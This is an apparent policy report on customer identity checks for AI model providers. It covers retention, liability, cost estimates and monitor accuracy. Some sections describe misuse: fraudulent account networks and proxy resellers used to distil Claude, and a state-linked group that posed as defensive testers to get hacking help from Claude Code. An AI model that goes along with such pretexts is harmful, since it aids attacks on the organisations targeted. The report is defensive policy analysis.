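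Ownership can also change after sign-up. Since February 2026, banks have been able to limit their checks on a company's owners to when the company first opens an account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures require another check. A similar rule would work reasonably well for model providers. They wouldn't have to collect annual forms from thousands of harmless companies, but they could still miss the sale of a customer's company, so customers should have to report a new controlling owner.

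### Refusal, suspension and appeal

Like the 2024 cloud proposal, the stablecoin proposal would require companies to plan for customers they can't verify. The plan would also have to cover when to file a report with the government. While checks continue, a model provider could let a customer keep using ordinary models. For example, a hospital waiting for approval of a security tool could still use them to write discharge letters.

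Suspensions should also be as narrow as the evidence allows. The provider can revoke a stolen key or block a single doctor who is misusing the model. Cutting off the whole hospital makes sense only if the hospital seems to be involved or can't control its users.

The stablecoin text doesn't list an appeal among the procedures for failed verification, although the 2024 cloud proposal included a way to correct mistakes. A law for models should require a reason for each refusal, a person who can overturn it, and a deadline, perhaps five working days for most cases and two for a hospital whose access has been suspended. The provider shouldn't have to explain how its detection works, but it can tell customers that their registration number doesn't match the register without helping an attacker.

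If an account is attacking a real network, the provider should cut off its access immediately and hear any appeal afterwards.

### Reports to government and sharing among providers

The incident-reporting bills in Congress mostly concern models rather than customers. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June. The bill would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovery. Commerce would tell congressional leaders about the most serious within 48 hours.

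The FRONTIER Act defines a "critical safety incident" as unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by the model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A customer who uses a model to extort $2 million from a hospital falls far below that threshold, as does one who tries to get help with a virus and fails. A duty to report such customers would need its own definition.

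The broad standard banks use for reporting suspicious activity would suit model providers badly, because novelists, students and security researchers all write things that look alarming out of context. A narrower rule would require a report only after a person had reviewed the case and found good reason to believe that the customer was attempting serious harm. The seven-day limit in the incident bill would be fast enough for most reports, but providers would need to report threats to life immediately.

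The report could identify the account and summarise the evidence, leaving investigators to get the full conversation through a court. This would reduce the conflict with communications privacy law that the Center for Democracy & Technology saw in the cloud proposal's training reports. It wouldn't remove the conflict, because even a summary can reveal what someone wrote.

Secret reports can also undermine the right to an appeal. American law prohibits banks from telling a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report. If model providers had to follow the same rule, a customer might receive a vague refusal and not know what to contest. One solution is to keep the report secret but give reasons for the suspension separately, unless a court approves a delay.

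Providers might also warn each other. American law already protects financial institutions that share information about suspected money laundering, and an equivalent for AI would help catch customers who spread an attack over several services. The risk is an industry blacklist, where one company's mistake locks someone out everywhere. Providers should share only specific facts, such as a stolen card or a forged company document, and each should make its own decision. A provider that reverses its finding should have to tell the others.

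### Keeping and deleting records

A stablecoin issuer would keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, and the verification records for five years after making them. The cloud proposal required at least two years. A longer period helps investigators, since victims may not discover a break-in for months. But under the five-year rule, a student who closes her account at 23 would have her details on file until she was 28.

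Under the stablecoin proposal, a customer's file needs only a description of her passport, not a picture. The description includes the type of document, its number, and where and when it was issued. A model provider could likewise delete the passport image and selfie after completing the check and any appeal. Deleting them would leave an investigator with less to examine if the passport turned out to be fake, but it would also reduce what a thief could steal.

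Drafters should make clear that a five-year duty to keep identity records doesn't cover prompts, which need a separate and much shorter retention limit. According to *Beyond Training*, Google documents retention periods of 90 days for its standard abuse monitoring and 60 days for a special tier covering models such as Claude Mythos.

They should also decide what happens to the data if the law ends. FinCEN plans a one-time deletion of the ownership data that American companies had already filed. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN won't delete Americans' details from filings made after 10 February 2027, even though Americans no longer have to supply them.

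### Who is responsible

The company that contracts with the customer can usually best verify the customer's identity. For a hospital that buys directly from Anthropic, that company is Anthropic. If the hospital buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon bills the hospital and runs the service, so Amazon should do the identity checks and most of the monitoring. The developer would still test the model and decide which tier it belongs in, since the cloud company may not know enough about the model.

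Anthropic and Amazon would need a way to share bans. Otherwise, a customer whom Anthropic had banned for an attack could buy access to the same model from Amazon that day.

An employee or app user shouldn't normally have to register with the developer, because their own company can identify them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway at a regulated financial-services company, through which staff and applications send requests to several providers. Each caller has an internal credential, and only the gateway holds the providers' keys. It records who made each request and blocks requests if the access check fails. A large, regulated company can evidently identify its own users this way, though a reseller with ten employees might find it harder.

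Resellers are the weakest part of this arrangement. *KBF* (2026) tested whether 28 "shadow" API endpoints were supplying the models they claimed to. Seven didn't statistically match the claimed model, and most of those were sold as premium Claude models. A company that misrepresents its models is unlikely to keep honest customer records, though the test didn't cover customer checks, and sellers in this grey market probably aren't typical of authorised resellers.

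Under the stablecoin proposal, an issuer can rely on another institution's customer check only if that institution has a federal regulator, and the issuer remains responsible for the check. AI resellers have no such regulator. Congress could create a register of approved resellers, or it could hold the upstream provider responsible and let it enforce the rules by contract. The second option is quicker to set up, but it requires every provider to inspect its own customers. Either way, companies would probably pass on many of the duties through contracts. According to a legal analysis reported by PYMNTS, developers' duties under an earlier draft federal AI bill were likely to reach other companies through vendor contracts.

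### Strict liability or a safe harbour

Under strict liability, a provider would pay a penalty whenever a banned customer gained access, however careful it had been. This is simple to enforce, and it encourages providers to find better checks than the regulator thought of. But no check catches every front company, so the cheapest way to avoid penalties is to refuse anyone slightly unusual, such as a new business or a foreigner with unfamiliar papers.

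A safe harbour would protect a provider that had followed reasonable procedures. The stablecoin proposal is close to this approach, since it requires a reasonable belief rather than certainty and reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations. The danger is that companies collect the right documents without thinking about what they show.

BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips falls in between. It presumes that a supplier knew of a restricted use if the buyer wouldn't answer questions. Jones Day notes that "knowledge" also includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. A law for models could offer a similar safe harbour, which a provider would lose if it ignored obvious warnings. The provider should have to prove that it made the required checks for restricted capabilities, but for ordinary accounts the regulator should have to prove that the provider failed to make them.

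Such a safe harbour wouldn't cover all liability. Civil liability under American sanctions is already largely strict, and a KYC law wouldn't change that unless Congress also amended the sanctions rules. Two other proposals that Crowell & Moring describe, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would allow lawsuits against developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. A provider that had checked its customers properly shouldn't be immune from those suits, because verifying a customer's identity doesn't make an unsafe agent safer.

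### Three customers

A student in Ohio pays $20 a month by card for an ordinary model. The provider collects her name, email address and country, and confirms the email address and the card. She has the same name as someone on a sanctions list, so the provider asks for her date of birth and clears her without needing her passport.

In her second month as a customer, a student accidentally publishes her API key with her coursework, and a stranger uses it to send thousands of requests. The provider notices the increase, revokes the key and emails her, and she makes a new one. The requests were spam rather than an attempt at serious harm, so the provider doesn't report anyone. If she later asks the model for help with a real break-in, it can refuse, and she can apply for restricted access if her course requires it. When she closes the account, the provider deletes her prompts within weeks and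 keeps her basic details for as long as the law requires.

A hospital has hired a security contractor in Lisbon to test its network, and she wants a hacking capability that the public can't use. Her firm gives its registration number and names its owners, she shows her ID, and the hospital supplies a letter listing the systems she may attack and the dates. The provider calls the hospital on the phone number listed on its website, because a forger could put any number on the letter.

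Two Portuguese citizens own the firm, so it passes the screening. If a company on the Entity List owned half of it, the firm wouldn't automatically face the same restrictions as that company today, but it would after 10 January if BIS lets the suspension end. Even then, it would be unclear whether API access needed a licence.

In the third week, her requests mention a server that isn't in the letter. The provider pauses her restricted access, leaves the hospital's own account alone, and asks for an explanation. The hospital replies that it has moved its patient records to that server and sends a new letter, so the provider restores her access the next day. If the hospital had never heard of the server, the provider would have kept her access closed and might have had to report her. Her access ends when the contract does. The provider keeps the identity records but should delete the letter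 much sooner, because its list of the hospital's systems is useful to an attacker.

**A reseller with 5,000 users** sells a coding assistant that runs on the provider's model. The reseller is in the high-volume tier, so the provider checks the reseller, its owners and its ultimate parent. The reseller runs the ordinary checks on its users, keeps their names and payment details, and sends the provider a scrambled user identifier with each request. Its contract forbids users from reselling access.

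The provider can audit the reseller without collecting the identities of all 5,000 users. If the reseller skipped the checks for 100 users (2%), a random sample of 150 files would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it were hiding only 10 users, the same sample would miss all of them about three times in four. Such an audit can catch a careless reseller but will probably miss one that is protecting a few dangerous customers, so the provider should itself verify any user who wants restricted capabilities.

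When one user repeatedly tries to attack a company's network, the provider blocks that identifier and asks the reseller for the user's name, which it needs for a report. If the reseller refuses, or its files turn out to be false, the provider can stop new sign-ups and then end the contract. Unless the reseller was helping the attacker, the provider would give thirty days' notice so that the other 4,999 users have time to move. The contract should also specify who takes over the customer files if the reseller goes out of business, since a small software company could easily close before a five-year record-keeping duty ends.

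## How well customer checks work, and where they fail

A customer check can deter people who don't want their real name on file. Those who carry on anyway need false papers or someone to front for them, which can slow them down. After an attack, investigators can use the check's records to find out who opened the account. A check can also stop a banned customer from coming back under a new email address.

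A check may do one of these well and the others badly. Having to submit a passport photo would probably make a teenager who wants to try hacking hesitate, but not an intelligence service that has a supply of passports and little to fear from investigators in another country.

Banks have verified their customers for decades, but their experience offers limited evidence of how well such checks work, because the official statistics mostly count the reports banks file about customers, not the crimes that checks at sign-up prevent.

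### The Cato Institute's argument

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, used banks' experience to argue against broad KYC duties for AI companies. It says that in one year the Bank Secrecy Act cost $59 billion in compliance and generated 28 million reports on customers but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. It expects reports from AI companies to be even less useful, because companies facing penalties for missing a risky customer would flag every borderline case.

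The think tank also gives an example that doesn't depend on these figures. Two users ask a model to help map a network's exposed services. One is testing the defences of a rural hospital system, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. Their requests are identical, so the provider has to ask who they are and what they are doing. The gang member lies, so the result of the check depends mostly on whether users answer honestly.

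This is a good argument against relying only on customers' own answers, but a weaker one against confirming those answers with someone else, such as by calling the hospital. These calls take staff time, so they suit a few thousand applicants for dangerous capabilities better than millions of ordinary accounts. Cato takes a fairly similar position. It accepts customer checks when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems, but for everyone else it would first try tougher penalties, better-funded investigators and better security.

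### Where the three figures come from

The $59 billion figure comes from Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023*. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, commissioned the study, and the study's first recommendation is to find the right outside partner. Forrester surveyed 160 managers at financial institutions in the United States and Canada, then multiplied the average spending they reported in each country by the number of institutions there.

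All the respondents worked for institutions with at least 100 employees, and 62% worked for institutions with at least $10 billion in assets. If Forrester applied their average to thousands of small banks and credit unions, the total is probably too high. The total also covers all work against financial crime, including sanctions screening, which banks would have to do even without the Bank Secrecy Act.

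Only part of this money pays for knowing the customer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the costs of 11 banks in 2018. GAO found that verifying customers' identities took 29% of their compliance spending on average, and reporting took 28%. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, but the two costs are separate, so a country could keep the identity checks and cut the reports.

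The number of reports is sound, but Cato's description of them is a little loose. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists five kinds of report, which total about 28.7 million. Three-quarters are currency transaction reports, which are filed automatically for cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even when the reason is innocent. Suspicious activity reports account for 4.8 million. About 1.8 million come from people declaring their own foreign accounts, so they aren't reports by banks on their customers.

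The figure of 275 investigations is an estimate, and it contains a mistake. Anthony (2026) explains how he reached it for Cato in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*. FinCEN had published only a percentage, saying that 11.7% of investigations by the tax agency's criminal division, IRS-CI, began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Anthony averaged earlier years to estimate that IRS-CI opened 2,631 investigations in 2025, and 11.7% of that is 308. The result is 275 only if he counts just the 89.3% of those 308 cases that began with a suspicious activity report.

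The real total was also higher than Anthony's estimate. IRS-CI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 1,380 new tax investigations and 1,412 others, or 2,792 altogether. A share of 11.7% is about 327 investigations, of which roughly 292 began with a suspicious activity report and 30 with a currency transaction report. Anthony's figure is therefore about 16% too low, but correcting it barely helps the banks' case, since 327 is still tiny next to 28.7 million.

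### Whether investigations measure the value of reports

A larger problem is that the ratio of reports to investigations, which makes the system look absurd, mainly reflects the size of one agency. IRS-CI has about 2,000 special agents and opened 2,792 investigations in the year. Even if every investigation had started with a bank report, there would still have been more than 10,000 reports for each one. The 11.7% share is more informative, but it also reflects poorly on the system. It was 15.8% in fiscal year 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IRS turns to bank data to investigate tax criminals*.

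The IRS thinks the reports are worth much more than this. It says its investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases in 2025, and that the main suspect had at least one filing in almost 89% of them (IRS, 2026). A report can be useful long after a case begins, for example by revealing a second bank account. But a suspect who runs a restaurant may have dozens of currency transaction reports because restaurants take cash. To judge the 89%, we would need to know how often similar people who aren't suspects have a filing.

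The IRS also advertises a 98% conviction rate for cases that used the reports, while IRS-CI's annual report gives 89% for all its cases. This comparison doesn't prove much. The reports figured in nearly nine-tenths of the cases that IRS-CI recommended for prosecution, so the conviction rate in the remaining tenth would have to be about 20% to pull the average down to 89%. More likely, the agency calculates the two rates differently.

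FinCEN adds that the FBI arrested 5,957 people in cases "tied to" bank reports. Reports were linked to 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's organised drug crime programme and 15.1% in its international terrorism programme. FinCEN doesn't say how many cases began with a report or how many would have failed without one. In its survey of about 1,400 users of the data, 86% to 92% called it helpful in various ways, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the value of the results.

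The auditors' findings support both sides. GAO's *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act* describes a survey in which more than 72% of staff at six federal agencies had used reports between 2015 and 2018 to find new suspects or expand a case. But GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to open only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. GAO concluded that FinCEN could cut unused reports without making the system less useful. Adjusting the $10,000 reporting threshold for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and removed at least 90% of the filings.

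The IRS wants to keep the present threshold for currency transaction reports because nearly half of its new investigations had a main suspect with a report under $20,000. That is a fair reason not to raise the threshold too far, but like the agency's other figures, it doesn't show whether the reports helped solve the cases.

GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies mostly don't record how useful the reports are. A law that took effect in 2021 required the government to publish statistics on how often reports lead to investigations, arrests and convictions. Anthony (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, told Congress in May that these statistics were five years overdue. A law for model providers could avoid this gap by requiring the government to record from the start what happens to each report.

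### What banking can teach model providers

Anthony's strongest argument is that if most reports help only after the police already suspect someone, the police could get the records from the bank with a warrant. Banks would not need to send the government millions of reports in advance.

This counts against mass reporting much more than against identity checks, because a warrant is of little use if the bank doesn't know who its customer is. FinCEN runs a service that sends suspects' names to thousands of financial institutions, which search for matching accounts. In fiscal year 2025 it sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per name. The search works even if nobody suspected the customer when the account opened, but the name on the account must be real.

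Anthony also recounts a former FinCEN director's story that the FBI valued the database as a place to find a suspect's verified name and address. He compares this to a phone book. A verified name and address would be very useful, though, to a model provider that has just discovered an attack. Banking therefore offers decent evidence that identity records help with attribution, but poor evidence that large numbers of routine reports uncover crimes.

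The evidence includes almost no numbers on deterrence, because nobody counts the launderers who gave up. Criminals who split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold are evidently changing their methods to avoid the reports, but they keep laundering money.

The success of customer checks also depends heavily on how well each bank carries them out. The IRS (2025) reported that flaws in TD Bank's anti-money-laundering controls allowed more than $670 million to be laundered through its accounts from 2019 to 2023. The bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties. TD Bank was subject to the same law as its competitors, so a legal KYC duty does not guarantee that checks work. A model provider with equally poor controls could attract the customers that stricter providers turn away.

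### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The best public evidence on model providers concerns distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

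OpenAI also told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. Three leading American developers disclosed similar campaigns that month.

These are accusations by competitors. Outsiders can't inspect the accounts or check how Anthropic connected them to particular companies, and a developer has commercial reasons to describe a rival's progress as copying. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) discusses how hard it is to distinguish theft from standard practice. But the complaint about false accounts doesn't depend on that distinction, because Anthropic didn't sell to customers in China, so the companies couldn't have used Claude openly from there.

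So a country block was already in place, and it failed. VPN Central's summary describes proxy networks that resold access and mixed the distillation requests with legitimate ones. It also mentions "hydra" clusters of accounts, a name that suggests new accounts kept replacing banned ones.

Photo ID would probably have made the campaigns more expensive. Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), a Chinese press article, argues that OpenAI's earlier limit of one organisation per document every 90 days ended the hoarding of accounts for resale. Under that limit, one document could verify four organisations a year, so 24,000 accounts would take 6,000 documents. Under OpenAI's present limit of one account or organisation per person, they would take 24,000 people.

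Huxiu's conclusion is still too strong, because a company could use fewer accounts and run more exchanges through each. The average account in Anthropic's figures handled only about 670 exchanges. With 500 accounts, each would have to handle 32,000, which is possible but much easier to notice. Identity checks and usage monitoring therefore work better together, because the checks make accounts harder to replace and monitoring makes it risky to use any one of them heavily.

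Checking who owns a customer would have helped only if one of the three companies had applied through a subsidiary. A company that buys from a reseller doesn't appear in the developer's files. To cover those sales, Anthropic would have needed to verify the resellers and require them to identify their customers.

Anthropic apparently identified the companies by comparing network addresses, payment patterns and other data across thousands of accounts, but by then the exchanges had taken place. The comparison did not require identity documents such as passports.

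### Hackers traced to their accounts

Hacking cases call for different checks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. Three months later it described a spying campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that had used the same tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases.

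Verifying the extortionist's identity could have made a real difference. Someone who works alone for money has to worry about arrest, and a name would have given the police a place to start. Limiting each person to one account would also have made it harder to return after the ban.

The spies had less reason to worry about identity checks, since a state can supply convincing papers and won't hand over its own officers. They told the model they worked for a security company doing defensive tests. A provider that reserved such work for vetted customers could have asked which organisations had agreed to the tests and then called them. This check seems the most likely of the usual ones to have stopped the campaign before it began, provided the model refused the same work to everyone who hadn't passed.

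In both cases Anthropic discovered the misuse by looking at the accounts' activity. This supports monitoring, but the sample is biased. Reports cover the attackers whom a provider caught and leave out criminals who gave up when asked for ID or were careful enough to go unnoticed.

Providers could measure some of this themselves. A company that introduces photo ID for one product can compare how many banned users return to that product with how many return to a similar one without the check. It could publish the result without explaining how it recognises returning users.

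### Borrowed names, resellers and divided work

Even a careful identity check can confirm only that a document is genuine and belongs to a real person, not that this person will use the account. IRS-CI describes how Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, helped North Korean computer workers steal Americans' identities and apply for remote jobs. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Because the identities were real, an employer who checked only whether the applicant existed would have found nothing wrong.

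A live selfie makes a stolen document harder to use, but it doesn't stop a willing accomplice from passing the check and then handing over the account. The check can still help with attribution, because investigators can find the accomplice afterwards. It may not help if the accomplice lives in a country that doesn't cooperate.

Resellers create the same difficulty on a larger scale, because an audit of a reseller's files can easily miss a few hidden customers.

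Customers can also divide a job among several providers, who would notice only if they shared information. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information about suspected money laundering, according to FinCEN, but only about 65,500 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, roughly one in 70, mentioned such sharing. Those reports may be unusually good. Even so, AI companies shouldn't expect permission to share information to quickly give them a complete picture of any customer.

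Customer checks can also fail when someone who was honest at sign-up later turns malicious. A security tester, for example, may lose his job and attack the network he used to defend. He passed every check truthfully, and he knows which requests look normal for someone in his position. Access that expires with his contract reduces the danger. His verified name may also make him hesitate, because he can't pretend to be somebody else.

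Customer checks are still useful despite these limits, because they keep out casual misusers and make access harder for determined ones. They are much less useful when people can get similar capabilities elsewhere without being checked.

### How long open-weight models let a restriction last

Open-weight models need no account, so an identity check on an API can limit access to a capability only until an open-weight model has it too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old and describe general ability.

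Open-weight models could gain hacking ability sooner or later than general ability, depending on what their developers train them to do. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's simulated company network, in results published in April 2026. If the general lag of three to eight months held for this test, an open-weight model would complete it between July and December 2026. Running each new open-weight model on the same network would measure the actual lag.

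For some capabilities the lag may be close to zero. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 is one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities behind the June 2026 order. Anthropic had accused the model's developer, Moonshot, of distillation.

Suppose open-weight models lag six months behind on a new hacking capability. A provider that restricts the capability to vetted customers from the first day keeps it from an attacker who can run a large open-weight model for at most six months. If the provider sells it to everyone for two months before adding the check, that falls to four months. Attackers who lack the skill or computers to run their own model stay locked out for longer, at least until someone offers them the open-weight model as a service without checking their identity.

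Customer checks might also lengthen the lag. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all publish open-weight models, so anything they learn from Claude's answers can end up in a model that anyone can download. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation. If blocking distillation delayed their next models by even a month, a restriction that would have lasted six months would last seven. This seems a better reason to check high-volume customers and resellers than catching individual hackers among them.

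The value of a six-month delay depends on what defenders can do with it. A cloud company that gets early access can find and fix many of its own flaws in that time. A hospital with old medical equipment may need years, because it has to wait for the manufacturer or buy new machines. The delay helps even less against a biological threat, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than six months.

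A legal duty to check customers should therefore let regulators move a capability out of the restricted tier when a freely available model can match it. Once such a model exists, the check still records who uses the hosted version, but a determined attacker can use the free one instead.

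## Access and cost for legitimate users

Nearly everyone who goes through a customer check is honest, so honest customers and the companies that serve them bear most of the burden. A provider pays for staff and software. A business customer must collect documents and answer questions about its owners and employees. An individual developer may spend an afternoon on the check, or lose access to a model that a project depends on. People the provider refuses can lose the most, although their losses don't appear in any company's accounts.

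### What providers would pay

The most detailed official cost estimate is for cloud companies, in the impact analysis that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published with its 2024 cloud proposal in the Federal Register (2024). The high estimate, $171.7 million a year, is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because BIS didn't know how many firms the rule would cover. The low estimate starts from 25 cloud companies. The high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although BIS thought most of them didn't resell cloud services.

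The figures for a single firm are more useful. BIS priced an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, which is twice the average wage, to cover benefits and overheads. On that basis it estimated that:

- writing an identification program takes 80 hours and costs $9,440 once
- keeping the program up to date costs between $4,872 and $39,624 a year, including lawyers' time
- the yearly certification to the government costs between $1,729 and $3,617
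- collecting and verifying one new customer's details takes about 20 minutes and costs $39

BIS expected each firm to open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year. A popular model provider probably gains more customers than that every day. BIS's cost estimate also leaves out the fees of verification companies, the time customers spend, and the sales a provider loses when customers give up. But the estimate may be too high in assuming that every firm would write its own program, since a reseller could adopt its supplier's. BIS lacked the data to put a value on the attacks the rule would prevent, so it couldn't show that the benefits exceed the costs.

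### A provider with a million accounts

A model provider would buy automated identity checks and have staff review the doubtful cases. Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* lists a price of $1.50 for checking an ID and a selfie. Trust Swiftly's *Identity Verification Pricing Comparison (2026 Update)* (2026) gives list prices from October 2026, including $1.35 at Sumsub and $0.80 at Veriff, both on their cheapest plans. Didit's *Verified API Access for AI Model Providers* advertises $0.33. All these figures come from companies that sell identity checks, and a large customer could probably negotiate a discount.

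Suppose a provider with a million accounts pays $1.50 per automated check and sends 5% of accounts to manual review, at BIS's figure of $39 each. The checks cost $1.5 million and the 50,000 reviews cost $1.95 million. The total is $3.45 million, or $3.45 per account.

| Accounts checked | Price per check | Share reviewed by staff | Automated checks | Staff reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
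| All 1,000,000 | $1.50 | 5% | $1,500,000 | $1,950,000 | $3,450,000 |
| All 1,000,000 | $0.33 | 5% | $330,000 | $1,950,000 | $2,280,000 |
| Riskiest 20,000 | $1.50 | 5% | $30,000 | $39,000 | $69,000 |
| Riskiest 20,000 | $1.50 | 25% | $30,000 | $195,000 | $225,000 |

Switching to a vendor that charges less than a quarter as much cuts the total cost by only a third, because the staff reviews cost the same. Halving the number of reviews would save almost as much, and 25,000 customers wouldn't have to wait for a review. Better photos might prevent some of these reviews, since Stripe says poor image capture is the most common reason for mistakenly rejecting legitimate users. The $39 figure is probably too high for a large provider, since a trained reviewer should cost less than an operations manager.

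If the provider checks only the riskiest 2% of accounts, the total falls to $69,000, one-fiftieth of the full cost. Staff would probably need to review risky accounts more often, but even if they review a quarter of them, the total is $225,000. The provider also has to identify the risky accounts. Didit charges $0.03 to analyse an account's device and network address, which would add $30,000 for a million accounts. The main drawback of checking so few people is that an attacker whose account looks ordinary never has to show an ID.

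Checking only 2% of accounts also saves customers time. Five-minute checks take a million customers about 83,000 hours in total, compared with about 1,700 hours if only 2% are checked. At $20 an hour, the 83,000 hours are worth $1.7 million, which is more than the provider pays for the automated checks.

Even Didit, which earns money from each check, advises against verifying everyone at sign-up. It suggests asking for ID when a customer wants something riskier, such as a much higher usage limit. In its hypothetical example of 100,000 developers, only 3% go through an identity or business check.

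### A monitor that is right 99% of the time

Providers can also use a monitor, software that looks for signs of misuse, to choose which accounts to investigate. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts are malicious, and the monitor catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 99 malicious accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones.

If 100 of a provider's one million accounts are malicious, a screening system that detects 99% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 99 malicious accounts and 9,999 honest ones. Only about 1% of the flagged accounts would be malicious, so banning them all automatically would ban 101 honest customers for every attacker.

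A person has to review the flags before the provider bans anyone. At $39 each, the reviews cost about $394,000, or roughly $4,000 for each attacker the monitor caught. That is good value if it prevents even a few serious attacks, since the Claude Code extortionist demanded more than $500,000 from some victims. The reviews also take nearly 3,400 hours. Two people could finish them in a year, but a provider that received a batch this size every week would need more than 80 reviewers.

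Reviewers make mistakes too. If they judge 95% of cases correctly, they ban 94 of the attackers and about 500 honest customers, so most of the people banned are still innocent, even after a fairly careful review. An appeal helps because the customer can supply evidence the reviewer didn't have, such as a letter from the company whose network she was testing.

If the monitor also caught the last attacker, these figures would hardly change. Lowering its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the number of honest customers it flags to about 1,000 and raise the malicious share of flagged customers to 9%.

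The same monitor also works much better on a group with a higher proportion of attackers. Suppose 80 of the 100 malicious accounts are among the riskiest 20,000, and the provider monitors only those. The monitor flags about 280 accounts, of which 28% are malicious. The provider misses the 20 attackers outside the group, but its staff can investigate 280 cases properly. For capabilities that could do severe harm, the provider might reasonably accept more false flags to miss fewer attackers.

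Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed about 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and less than 0.4% of bans.

In the previous six months, Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs and Billing Separately* reports 52,000 appeals in that period, of which 1,700, or about 3%, led to reversals. Bans then rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them, and the totals don't show which.

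These bans cover all kinds of rule-breaking, so they don't measure how often identity checks fail. The 42,000 reversals are also an imperfect count of errors, because some innocent users never appeal. The 11% reversal rate can't be applied to all 11.4 million bans, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

### Business customers

A business check may take only a few minutes for a company with tidy records, but it can go badly wrong when several people share the work. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a company that wanted to publish an app says a staff member started OpenAI's verification and the company's authorised representative then scanned his own ID. OpenAI's system rejected the mismatch, and after that none of the account's owners, including the representative, could restart the process. The hospital's IT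 manager and its legal representative could easily make the same mistake.

A ban can be more disruptive than a failed check. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs and Billing Separately* warns that a whole company can lose access to Claude at once, and that appeals and billing may be handled separately from the ban. A company that depends on a model would benefit from knowing in advance who can file an appeal and whether its subscription continues while the appeal is pending.

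Nationality rules may also require a customer to give some of its staff access and deny it to others. HSF Kramer points out that a multinational team with access in the United States might not be allowed to share it with foreign colleagues.

Suppose an American software company has 30 engineers in Denver, six of them on temporary visas, and ten more in Warsaw. Under an order like the one in June 2026, only the 24 Denver engineers who aren't on temporary visas could use the model. The company would have to ask about immigration status, set up separate accounts, and stop engineers from passing the model's answers to colleagues without access. It might reasonably move the whole team to a weaker model instead. The best-documented case is Legion LegalTech, whose Canadian developers lost access to Fable 5, although Anthropic's shutdown cut off its American staff too.

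### Individual developers

Developers who work alone have no colleague whose ID they can use if their own fails. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, Chenchaohsun describes trying to verify with a Taiwanese identity card. OpenAI's check reported an identity mismatch and blocked further attempts. Chenchaohsun suspected that the software had compared Chinese characters on the card with an English name on the account, but couldn't confirm it. The developer had a passport with the English name ready, but OpenAI's support staff replied that they could neither allow another attempt nor reset the check by hand.

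The developer kept access to existing models but not to the advanced ones the project needed, and planned to open a new account. A banned attacker would also open a new account, so OpenAI could mistake an honest developer working around a technical fault for someone evading a ban.

Other developers had trouble because they had more than one legitimate account. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, the user murillobrand says he verified his personal account first and then couldn't verify his business account, which was the one that mattered. A reply suggested using another ID or waiting 90 days. Waiting would no longer help under OpenAI's current, stricter limit.

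Verification requirements can also cost users money or delay them for months. A customer in *Unable to verify organization* paid before learning of the requirement and reports that OpenAI declined to give a refund. In *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, one user succeeded after waiting three or four months, a long delay for a developer whose competitors can use the newer model immediately.

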